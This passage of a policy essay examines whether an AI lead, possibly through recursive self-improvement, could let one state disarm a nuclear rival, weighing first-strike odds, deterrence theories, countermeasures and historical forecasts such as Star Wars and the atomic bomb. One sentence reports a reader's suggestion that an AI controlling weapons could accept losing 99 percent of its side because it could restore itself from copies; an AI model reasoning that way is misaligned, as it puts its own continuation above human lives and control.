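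The rival's armed forces can be just as slow, as the Soviet navy was during parts of the Cold War. But the rival has the easier task, because it needs only one countermeasure that saves enough warheads, while a leader planning a disarming strike has to make sensors, missiles, cyber attacks and interceptors work together on the same day.

### Whether AI is accelerating its own development

An intelligence explosion is the leader's best hope of shortening all these delays. AI systems doing AI research would produce better systems, which would then do the research faster, so a small lead might grow into a huge one before the rival could catch up.

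Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in researchers or computing power. In their basic model there are two feedback loops. In one, past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI discovers better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if

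a + b × c > 1

where a is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, b the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities, and c the effect of those capabilities on the rate of discovery. If a were 0.5 and b were 0.8, for example, c would have to exceed 0.625. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, a is well below one, so the second loop would have to make up the difference.

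Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how close AI is to self-sustaining acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common score for AI models. Self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, or about four times as productive over ten points. Since the arrival of AI coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, which would make research about 2.4 times as productive over ten points. However, the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold in the near future.

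The estimate is very loose, as two of the paper's authors say in a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Shortages of data, computing power or time for experiments might end an acceleration early, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They conclude that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit entire files. By the company's own count, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its software in May 2026. That figure measures who writes the code, which is only part of what determines how fast research moves.

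A test by METR gave less support to the fast view. It was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and allowed them to spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

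*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. If the comparison is right, an agent's early successes will overstate what it can do later, unless better models can make the harder improvements.

Even if researchers crossed the threshold, military technology might not accelerate at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI software, from the "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. Designing and testing an undersea sensor would presumably require broad capabilities, which might improve much more slowly.

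### The size of the American lead over China

Pimpale puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI, though he says the lead could easily reverse. He also thinks slower AI progress would favour China, because its greater industrial capacity would help it build chips and power data centres.

Seven months is much shorter than the two to five years he gives for a breakout. If both countries advanced at the same speed, then seven months into the American programme China would have AI as capable as the AI the United States started with, and the programme would still have at least 17 months to run. China could use that AI to cut its costs and design countermeasures. The United States would do better if its AI sped up research more than China's did. If American progress ran at twice the Chinese rate for three years, a seven-month lead would grow to more than three and a half years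 of Chinese progress.

So far, ideas have spread quickly between AI companies. OpenAI introduced a new way of reasoning step by step before answering in its o1 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon used it in R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of trying to copy Claude's behaviour by training their models on its answers. Pimpale expects a lagging state to combine such copying with sabotage and the theft of research secrets. He thinks cyber attacks could delay the leader by several months in total, about as long as the present lead.

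The gap could widen if governments treated AI research as a military secret, because researchers could no longer take what they knew from one laboratory to the next. But stricter security would also slow the leader's work.

### Cheap countermeasures and the limits of genius

A state that falls behind in AI may not need equally advanced technology to protect its weapons. Even with mediocre AI, it could use netting, decoys and faster launchers, and in a crisis it could attack the satellites that track those launchers. Pimpale may be right that the leader would invent responses faster, but the leader would also have to build each one, while its rival can repeat a cheap measure many times.

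Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that war limits what even a perfect intelligence can achieve, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. If a rival's crew uses a random number to choose which of ten identical shelters to park its launcher in, even the best possible AI, without other information, would guess correctly only one time in ten. It could recommend striking all ten, but that would take ten warheads, and the rival could build more shelters. The outcome would then depend partly on the relative cost of shelters and warheads. This doesn't always favour the rival, since the United States found its own plan to shuffle missiles among shelters too expensive.

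Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they also took an enormous risk. If French and British commanders had reacted sooner, they might have cut off the advancing army. An AI could identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. The AI might also have blind spots that an opponent could exploit.

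He is just as doubtful about speed. In Ukraine, both armies have responded to drones with jamming and netting. An army that relies on advanced machines also has to keep replacing the ones it loses, so the rate of resupply limits how much it gains from making decisions faster. He concludes that the first state to use AGI in its armed forces would have real but comparatively small advantages.

This is good evidence about conventional wars between well-armed opponents. It is less useful against the nuclear scenarios, because Weisiger assumes that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, which is what the other side disputes. The success of Stuxnet also casts some doubt on his claim that AI has no reliable way into computers isolated from the internet.

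A threatened state could also diversify its means of retaliation. Generous and colleagues note that the United States has developed weapons it chose not to deploy, and that some of these don't share the weaknesses of its present forces. A state that kept adding new kinds of weapons could probably always retaliate, though they warn that this might start an arms race.

Pimpale considers a more desperate option, in which the rival would detonate bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible on its own territory. These bombs would need no missiles, so no interceptor could stop them. But they would harm the rival's own people far more than the leader's, and an attacker might destroy them before they went off.

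Many of these measures would make deterrence more dangerous even if they preserved it. Winter-Levy points out that accidents are more likely when launchers are driven faster, and when commanders who fear losing contact with their forces give junior officers the authority to fire.

### Visible projects and invisible advances

The rival's chances depend heavily on how early it starts on countermeasures. Pimpale accepts that a state could not disguise large fields of interceptors or a network of them in orbit. In the Cold War, the Soviet Union responded to American missile-defence plans by building more warheads and developing ways to evade interception. A rival that saw construction begin would have several years to do the same. Spreading sensors across an ocean would also give the rival plenty of warning.

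Better analysis of existing intelligence would be much harder to see. Winter-Levy says that rivals might not know about such a breakthrough, which could give the leader a more significant window. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Rivals might not even know that AI research had begun to accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which feedback can start to amplify itself before the acceleration becomes visible, and in which rapid progress can also happen without such feedback.

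The most plausible way for an AI lead to outrun countermeasures is therefore an advance that rivals cannot see. The United States already has 1,770 deployed warheads, and China has 475 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. If new software could suddenly locate all the mobile launchers, American forces might threaten them without building any new weapons that Beijing could see.

But the software could extract only the information already in the data, so it would not reveal a launcher under radar-proof netting or a submarine beyond the range of every sensor. China can also take precautions without proof of a breakthrough, such as building decoys or moving its launchers more often in response to the general progress of AI. And if the leader used the advance to threaten China, it would reveal what it could do and prompt China to start work on a countermeasure.

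## From a technical advantage to a decision to strike

A government that found its rival's arsenal vulnerable would still have to decide whether to attack. The whole attack would be less likely to succeed than any one part of it, and the attacker could lose its largest cities if it failed.

### The chance that every part works

Suppose a splendid first strike against Russia must destroy the silos, the submarines, the mobile launchers, the bombers and any stored warheads that surviving crews could still use. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of these five groups, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, the attacker would need about 99 percent for each group.

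In practice the chances would not be independent, because all five requirements would probably depend on the same AI system and on surprise. If a single shared condition decided everything, all five would be met or missed together, and the overall chance would rise to 95 percent. Correlation can also lower the attacker's chance. Aircraft and warheads used against submarines are not available for mobile launchers, so success at one task can make failure at another more likely. In the worst case, where no two requirements fail together, the overall chance falls to 75 percent.

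Shared causes of failure also make a failed attack worse for the attacker. If the chances of destroying each part of the arsenal were independent, about nine in ten failed attacks would leave only one part intact. But a single shared cause, such as a warning that reached Moscow a day early, could leave nearly the whole arsenal intact.

Five requirements is also a very short list. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that a disarming strike would depend on many thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 steps were essential and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the attack would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. A sensible planner would include enough spares that few steps were essential, but spares protect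 against broken equipment and would not help if a decoy fooled all of them.

If 5 percent of each arsenal survived, Russia would have about 90 of its deployed warheads left and the United States about 89. China would have 31 from its whole stockpile of 620. SIPRI's yearbook press release, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimates that North Korea has assembled around 60 warheads, of which about three would survive.

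Two attacks with the same average result can carry very different risks. An attack that always leaves Russia with 90 warheads has about the same average as one with a 95 percent chance of leaving none and a 5 percent chance of leaving all 1,796.

### Losing two cities or twenty

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear experts are deeply divided over what a partly successful strike would be worth. He says most academics believe in assured retaliation, the view that a few surviving weapons deter about as well as many. If AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the other 10 percent would still devastate American cities. People who hold this view think targeting a rival's retaliatory forces is pointless and makes war more likely.

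Damage limitation has long been American government policy, though it has less support among academics. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing 20. They also think a rival will take American threats to escalate more seriously if it believes the United States can limit its own losses.

The two views differ most on the value of a partial AI advantage. If assured retaliation is right, AI that raises the share of enemy weapons destroyed from 50 to 95 percent gives the attacker almost no usable advantage. If damage limitation is right, each improvement is worth having, and AI could change the nuclear balance long before it made a splendid first strike possible.

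In calm times both views advise against attacking, since no prize is worth even two cities. They diverge in a crisis, when a leader fears that the rival is about to strike. Let D be the number of warheads that would land if the rival struck first, and d the number that would land if the leader did. A leader who only wants to minimise the expected number should strike if the probability of a rival attack is greater than

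d / D

Suppose the rival could land 500 warheads by striking first, but only 100 after absorbing an attack. The threshold is then 20 percent. If AI reduced the 100 to 25, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. A partial advantage could therefore make a war less destructive for the leader's country and also easier to start. But if the leader regards 25 nuclear explosions as no more acceptable than 500, the threshold stays close to 100 percent.

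The formula doesn't count the people the strike would kill in the rival's country. It also treats the rival's intentions as fixed, although a rival that knew the leader was tempted to strike would have more reason to fire first. Fearon thinks a first strike is more likely to come from this kind of mutual fear, in an intense crisis or at the start of a war, than from a leader's calm decision to exploit an advantage.

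Saving 18 cities would save millions of lives, which is a strong reason to limit damage once a nuclear war has begun but a much weaker reason to expect a leader to start one. Winter-Levy adds that technology can't determine how much damage is unacceptable. That depends on the stakes and the leader's psychology, so nobody can specify it in advance.

### Whether a leader would trust the plan

Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine officials telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that none of China's countermeasures had worked. He would then have to risk the country on that belief by launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons in an operation that nobody had been able to test.

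Fearon compares a disarming strike with running a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but whose operators can learn from experience. A disarming strike would happen only once. AI could build better simulations of the strike, but officials would find it hard to tell a better forecast from a misleading one.

The president's doubts about the system limit how much its forecasts can reassure him. Suppose it forecasts a 99 percent chance of success, but he thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the forecast rests on a mistake that would make the attack fail. His own estimate should then be about 89 percent (0.9 × 0.99). Even if the forecast rose to 99.99 percent, his estimate should stay just below 90 percent until he found an independent reason to trust the system more.

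An attacker could test parts of the plan. It could follow a rival's submarines for years and check the AI's predictions against reports from its own submarines. It could also fire missiles at replica silos. A president whose AI had been right about thousands of matters might trust it about the strike too. But no peacetime test would show how the rival's crews behave under nuclear attack, or what the rival has kept in reserve for a war.

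AI may also give leaders new reasons for doubt. Fearon points out that better cyberattacks make it harder for an army to know whether an enemy has penetrated its systems, or whether a failure is its own fault. He thinks this could be a mild force for peace if both sides had the problem.

How much confidence is enough depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. If success is worth G and failure costs L, both compared with not attacking, the strike has a positive expected value only when the chance of success is greater than

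L / (L + G)

A leader who considers failure 100 times as bad as success is good would need about a 99 percent chance of success to justify a strike. The 77 percent chance in the earlier example would be enough only for a leader who considers failure less than about 3.4 times as bad as success is good.

Some leaders might accept such odds because they expect disaster if they do nothing, which makes L smaller. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues' collection, gives the example of Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks leaders usually avoid risks they know are large, but says major wars often begin when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions.

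Governments may also differ in how much they care about their own losses. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a democratic United States would need near certainty before striking, while an authoritarian government might settle for less. One reader suggests in a comment on the essay that an AI could accept the destruction of 99 percent of its own side, because it could rebuild from the surviving 1 percent and restore itself from copies. If such an AI controlled the weapons, most of the reasons humans have for caution would not apply.

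Authoritarian leaders might also be confident for bad reasons. Matt Korda, quoted by SIPRI, warns that they may not receive accurate information in a nuclear crisis. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities, so a poor system that a president trusted could be more dangerous than a good one he distrusted.

### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

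The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union in that time. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and did not want to fight another war or look like the aggressor. He sees this as evidence that ethical and political restraints can stop a state from using all the power it has.

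One objection is that the early bombs were too few and too weak to be decisive. By declassified American figures, the United States had nine in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. Most had a yield of around 20 kilotons, a small fraction of that of later hydrogen bombs, and propeller-driven bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet defences. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a surrender. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into western Europe.

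The objection is strong. American restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it could disarm its rival, because the United States never could. Its leaders also had a conventional war to fear, even if no Soviet bomb could reach them.

The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, although he had no nuclear weapons. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year until he lifted the blockade. The Soviet Union also tightened its control of eastern Europe and continued its bomb project. Stalin may have guessed that the American stockpile was small, so a sole nuclear power with thousands of modern warheads might have much more influence.

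### Threatening to disarm a rival

A state that could disarm its rivals might not need to attack them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib argue that if AGI made one country the only nuclear power, it could dictate terms to the rest of the world, perhaps demanding tribute or annexing large territories. They are unsure whether AGI could eliminate every other country's nuclear weapons. The weapons can work with 1950s technology, and hackers can't reach them directly because they aren't connected to a network.

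A leader needs less confidence to threaten a strike than to launch one, because it can still back down if the rival refuses its demands. The rival also can't test whether its weapons would survive, so even an unreliable disarming capability might frighten it into concessions. But a rival that knows the leader can back down has more reason to refuse. Making the threat would also reveal the leader's advantage.

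The rival could respond in ways that would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it could let more people order a launch, build a "dead hand" that fires unless someone sends it a coded signal at regular intervals, or threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile large enough to cause a nuclear winter.

A rival might also attack before the leader's advantage was complete. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that a state could feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed its deterrent was about to become useless.

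Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, because resolve matters more than strength in them. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An AI advantage that reduced the leader's expected losses would let it bid more, but a rival that cared more about the outcome could still outbid it. This favours the threatened state when the leader demands its territory or the removal of its government, since the leader can survive without getting either.

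North Korea, Fearon's main example, has 7 percent of America's population and a far smaller nuclear arsenal. Fearon thinks Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him. Despite its advantage, the United States has had no noticeable ability to make him give up his weapons.

North Korea's nuclear weapons have probably made its government safer, but they can't explain its survival on their own. Its conventional weapons can devastate Seoul, which is close to the border. It also went more than half a century without another American invasion before its first nuclear test in 2006.

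### Going around nuclear weapons

The leading state might instead leave its rivals' arsenals alone and use AI where nuclear threats are not credible. Goldstein and Salib think it would gain most in proxy wars, because nuclear powers generally don't threaten to use nuclear weapons in them. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine. If China won the race to AGI and deterrence held, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to project power abroad. Goldstein and Salib doubt, for example, that Washington could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

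Fearon agrees that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. But Goldstein and Salib go too far when they say an AGI superpower could pick proxy fights "with impunity". Fearon lists Taiwan and Kashmir among the disputes that could lead to nuclear war because the states involved care so much about them, and an AI advantage on the battlefield would not change that.

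*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a slower approach, in which the leading country demands one small concession at a time. To secure Taiwan's independence, the United States could build overwhelming conventional forces and use propaganda to persuade the Chinese elite that a war would end in an embarrassing defeat. Deniable attacks could meanwhile slow China's industry and military research, widening the American lead.

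Mueller's chapter partly supports this approach. He thinks major wars between great powers are the easiest to deter because everyone can see how destructive they would be. Smaller attacks can seem to involve smaller losses and less risk, and below some threshold they carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation. But nobody, including the victim, knows for certain where that threshold is. The essay on the second strike acknowledges the same problem, noting that a leader might endure a great deal of pain and then react violently to a minor insult.

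The leading state would therefore need to predict or manipulate its rival's decisions. According to the essay, superhuman AI would probably be very persuasive, but a leader with trusted AI advisers could resist it. Fearon, who is more sceptical, expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and distrustful, as social media already has. He considers it fanciful that AI could persuade most of a population to adopt whatever view its owner wanted.

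The main precedent for economic pressure is the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. The cost of competing with the richer United States contributed to its fall, which shows that nuclear weapons can't protect a government from internal collapse. But the Cold War lasted more than 40 years, American policy was only one of several causes, and Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that still limits what Washington can do. AI-driven growth might shorten the process without removing a rival's weapons.

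According to the essay, smaller nuclear states are likely to be easier targets because they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries. Its example is North Korea, which relies on China for coal and food. China has never fully used that leverage, partly because it fears what would follow if North Korea collapsed. North Korea has kept expanding its arsenal under severe international sanctions. Winter-Levy describes the record of using sanctions, cyber attacks and information campaigns against nuclear-armed states as extremely mixed, "to put it very generously".

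### Vietnam and Afghanistan

A state that had removed its rivals' nuclear weapons might still be unable to control those rivals. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestionable technological superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons. He thinks the idea of a decisive strategic advantage wrongly treats different kinds of power as the same, including the power to defeat an army and the power to make a country do what one wants.

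These were limited wars, however. The United States held back in Vietnam partly because it feared a wider war with China and the Soviet Union, a danger that would be much smaller if the United States could disarm them. In Afghanistan it was trying to build a new state, which is harder than forcing an existing government to change its foreign policy. The two defeats are good evidence that better weapons don't easily give a country control of a hostile population, but weaker evidence that a government without a deterrent would resist demands backed by the threat of nuclear attack.

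AI could also change some of the conditions that led to the defeats. Robot soldiers would reduce casualties, which turned many Americans against the war in Vietnam, and automated surveillance could make it harder for insurgents to hide. But an occupier would still need local people to run courts, collect taxes and keep order. Fearon argues that tasks like these, which require many people with conflicting aims to change what they do, are much harder for AI than well-defined problems such as chess or predicting how a protein folds.

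## How analysts test forecasts of decisive weapons

Nobody can test a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so analysts have to judge forecasts about it indirectly. They have five main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review panel, which compares the performance a weapon needs with the best achieved so far | Physical limits and large gaps in performance | Secret results, and how fast a gap will close |
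| Move-and-countermove analysis, which works out how an opponent would respond | Weapons that work only against a passive enemy | Responses nobody thought of |
| Historical comparison with earlier forecasts | Common errors and typical delays | A weapon with no real precedent |
| Expert forecasts with dates and probabilities | Overconfidence, once the dates have passed | Mistakes that most experts share |
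| Tabletop exercise, in which people play through a crisis | How people might decide under pressure | Whether such a crisis could happen |

### Reagan's promise and the X-ray laser

Analysts used several of these methods to test the forecast behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a system that could destroy nuclear missiles before they reached American soil. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The government set up the programme the following year, and many people expected it to rely heavily on lasers and particle beams.

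The boldest claims were about the X-ray laser. A nuclear explosion in space would send X-rays through a bundle of thin metal rods, and each rod would emit a beam in the instant before the blast destroyed it. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested the idea underground. In December 1984 Edward Teller, the laboratory's co-founder, wrote to officials that a device the size of an executive desk might shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons research, thought Teller was badly overstating the results, and resigned from that post in 1985. Physicists also found that instruments in some of the tests had made the beam look brighter than it was.

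The tests were secret, so most outside scientists could not check Teller's claims when he made them.

### The physicists' review of 1987

The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, published in April 1987, was the most thorough public review. The panel included scientists from the Air Force, West Point and the Sandia weapons laboratory as well as universities, so it was not a group of outside opponents. The panel compared each proposed weapon with what missile defence would require.

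| Weapon | Best result the panel reported | What missile defence would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 100 times more power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more power |
| Excimer laser, which emits ultraviolet pulses | About 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 10,000 times more energy |
| Electron beam, guided along a channel made by a laser | 95 metres | More than 1,000 kilometres to destroy missiles |

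Sensors, mirrors and power supplies needed similar improvements at the same time. The panel accepted that researchers had made an X-ray laser work, but said nobody had proved that a militarily useful one was possible. The atmosphere would also block its beam below about 80 kilometres, so if a missile finished burning below that altitude, the laser could hit it only later in its flight.

The panel said there was too little information to decide whether beam weapons were possible, and that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" to make an informed decision. It did not consider costs or strategic stability, and it did not examine the software in detail.

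Critics thought the panel had underestimated the pace of research. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory published a more optimistic paper that May, and he challenged the panel's co-chairs on ten technical issues in *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987). The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* pointed out that one particle-beam accelerator had performed much better than expected.

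Progress was slow. In 2010 an iodine laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a short-range missile while its engines were burning. The laser's power was roughly a megawatt, about 200 times the 1987 figure but only about 1/500 of what the panel thought missile defence would need. The comparison is rough, because the aircraft fired from much closer than a satellite would. The Pentagon cancelled the project in 2011.

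### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms-control adviser, proposed a test that didn't require predicting how lasers would develop. In a February 1985 speech, he said the United States should deploy new defences only if they were survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". They had to be survivable because a defence that was easy to destroy would tempt an enemy to strike first. Being cost-effective at the margin meant that extra defence had to cost less than the extra missiles or countermeasures needed to overcome it (a cost-exchange ratio below one). Congress wrote both criteria into law later that year.

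The criteria are related. If the cost ratio is r when nobody attacks the defence, and a share q of the defence survives an attack, the defender has to buy 1/q times as much to end up with the same protection. The defence is then cost-effective only if

r / q < 1

so the share that survives has to be larger than the cost ratio. With a ratio of 0.4, for example, more than 40 percent of the satellites would have to survive. This leaves out what the enemy spends on attacking them, which would help the defender.

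The physicists' findings suggested that beam weapons would have difficulty meeting either criterion. The physicists called the survival of valuable satellites "problematic" and thought Soviet countermeasures, including attacks on the satellites, might be easier and cheaper to develop than the weapons.

Nitze's criteria work well for identifying a defence that would lose a long arms race. They are less useful for assessing a window of vulnerability, because a defence that fails the cost test could still work for a year or two before the enemy responds, which might be long enough for an AI-enabled first strike.

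### How the Soviet Union responded

Analysts tracing moves and countermoves in 1983 could have predicted that the Soviet Union would look for cheaper ways to get missiles through missile defences. It did, but it also responded in ways that a purely strategic analysis would probably have missed.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet defence-industry adviser. A Soviet commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. The defence industry still used the American programme to win support for its own projects, many of which it had started years earlier. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for space weapons. Their aim was to create a technical base by 1995 in case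 the country needed a multi-layered defence, without committing it to deploy one.

The Soviet Union soon concentrated on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons instead of matching the American missile defence programme system for system. Podvig (2013) says it started several projects in the mid-1980s to build intercontinental missiles that could defeat such a defence. He concludes that the American programme encouraged Moscow to invest in missiles, exactly the opposite of its supporters' claim that it would persuade Moscow such investment was futile.

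The Strategic Defense Initiative's effect on the Cold War is still disputed. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in ending the conflict, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig finds that it made arms control harder. The Soviet documents he uses are valuable because earlier histories relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out.

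By 1993, when the Clinton administration replaced the programme, the United States had spent roughly $30 billion on it without deploying a shield. The research contributed to later interceptors that destroy their targets by collision, including a version of the Patriot, which are useful but fall far short of what Reagan promised.

RAND researchers now apply move-and-countermove analysis to AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against defence. It recommends that American forces use AI to support mass, deception, decentralised command and cyber resilience. Because the study examines both sides of each contest, it is less likely to assume that only one side has new technology. It can still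 miss a weapon that doesn't fit any of the four contests.

### Nanotechnology forecasts that gave dates

In August 2003, Chris Phoenix, director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, said there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take as little as ten years. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports his forecast.

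The ten years ended in 2013 without a working system. Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, found that factories were making nanomaterials by the tonne for products such as sunscreen, clothing and electronics. But she wrote that the prediction of nanotechnology weapons capable of changing the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". Phoenix's outer date of 2033 is seven years away.

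It is hard to say how wrong the ten-year forecast was, because Phoenix said only that it "may" happen. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a probability p and scoring it as

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gave molecular manufacturing a 90 percent chance by 2013 would score 0.81, while someone who gave it 10 percent would score 0.01. One result says little about a forecaster, but dozens can reveal overconfidence.

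Forecasts about AI weapons are often just as hard to score. According to The Washington Times (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate committee that AGI "might" bring a decisive "wonder weapon". The warning is reasonable, but nobody can test it because it has no date or probability. Forecasts of AGI itself have dates, but these varied widely at a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026). Participants also said that definitions of AI based on benchmark tests were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. Even an accurate forecast of test scores would therefore do little to help analysts judge whether AI could find a submarine.

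### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the strongest evidence against dismissing every speculative weapon. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need less than a kilogram of uranium-235. A British review panel, the MAUD Committee, concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was possible. The committee expected a bomb to need about 11 kilograms of uranium, explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT and be ready by the end of 1943.

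The panel was right on the most important question but badly wrong about the details. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT and was ready in 1945.

It had an advantage over the panel of 1987 because the main scientific uncertainties were about uranium, whose properties physicists could measure and no enemy could change. A shield against Soviet missiles had to work against engineers trying to defeat it. Most of the AI scenarios resemble the shield, because rivals can change their submarines, launchers and decoys. Aschenbrenner's appeal to completely new scientific paradigms is closer to the case of the bomb, because rivals might have no countermeasure ready if an AI found an unknown physical effect.

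Sceptical experts can be wrong too. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, told the Senate in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket would be impossible "for many years". The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile less than 12 years later.

### Choosing cases when the pace of research may change

The atomic bomb succeeded, Reagan's missile shield failed, and molecular manufacturing has not appeared. Even if these three cases were a random sample, one success in three would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. They are far from random, because people remember spectacular successes and expensive failures.

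Analysts tend to forget ideas that failed early. In 1935 British officials asked whether a radio "death ray" could disable an aircraft or its crew. Calculations showed that it would need far too much power, but also that radio waves might detect aircraft, which led to Britain's radar network. An analyst could count this as a failed forecast of a death ray or as the start of a technology that changed the war.

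The choice of case can also determine the conclusion. Aschenbrenner compares an AI lead with the Gulf War, which makes a quick victory look likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller look at how the Cold War rivals stabilised their nuclear competition, and recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Analysts can reduce this bias by writing down a rule for choosing cases before they know the results, such as including every weapon that a government review called potentially decisive between 1930 and 2000.

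Even a good sample would come from a time when people did all the research. Suppose a kind of weapon has had a 5 percent chance of appearing in any given decade. If AI made all the work ten times faster, the next decade would contain a century of research, and the chance would be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if half the time were spent on testing and construction that AI could not speed up, the work would go only about 1.8 times faster, and the chance would be about 9 percent.

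Analysts can therefore still use history if they apply it separately to each stage of the work. The physicists' "decade or more" of research might shrink to a couple of years, while launching thousands of satellites might still take about as long.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's Day After AGI exercises study how a government might respond to an AI crisis. Girven, a team member, reported that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

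*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours as members or advisers of a fictional US National Security Council, 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players discuss a crisis and recommend a response, then do so again after the crisis takes an unexpected turn. Notetakers record which issues divided the players and which capabilities the players wished they had.

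*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which, according to Girven, even experienced policymakers struggled. Players first learned that China's leaders had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and wanted government support.

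They often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check technical claims quickly and to have a framework for working with the companies.

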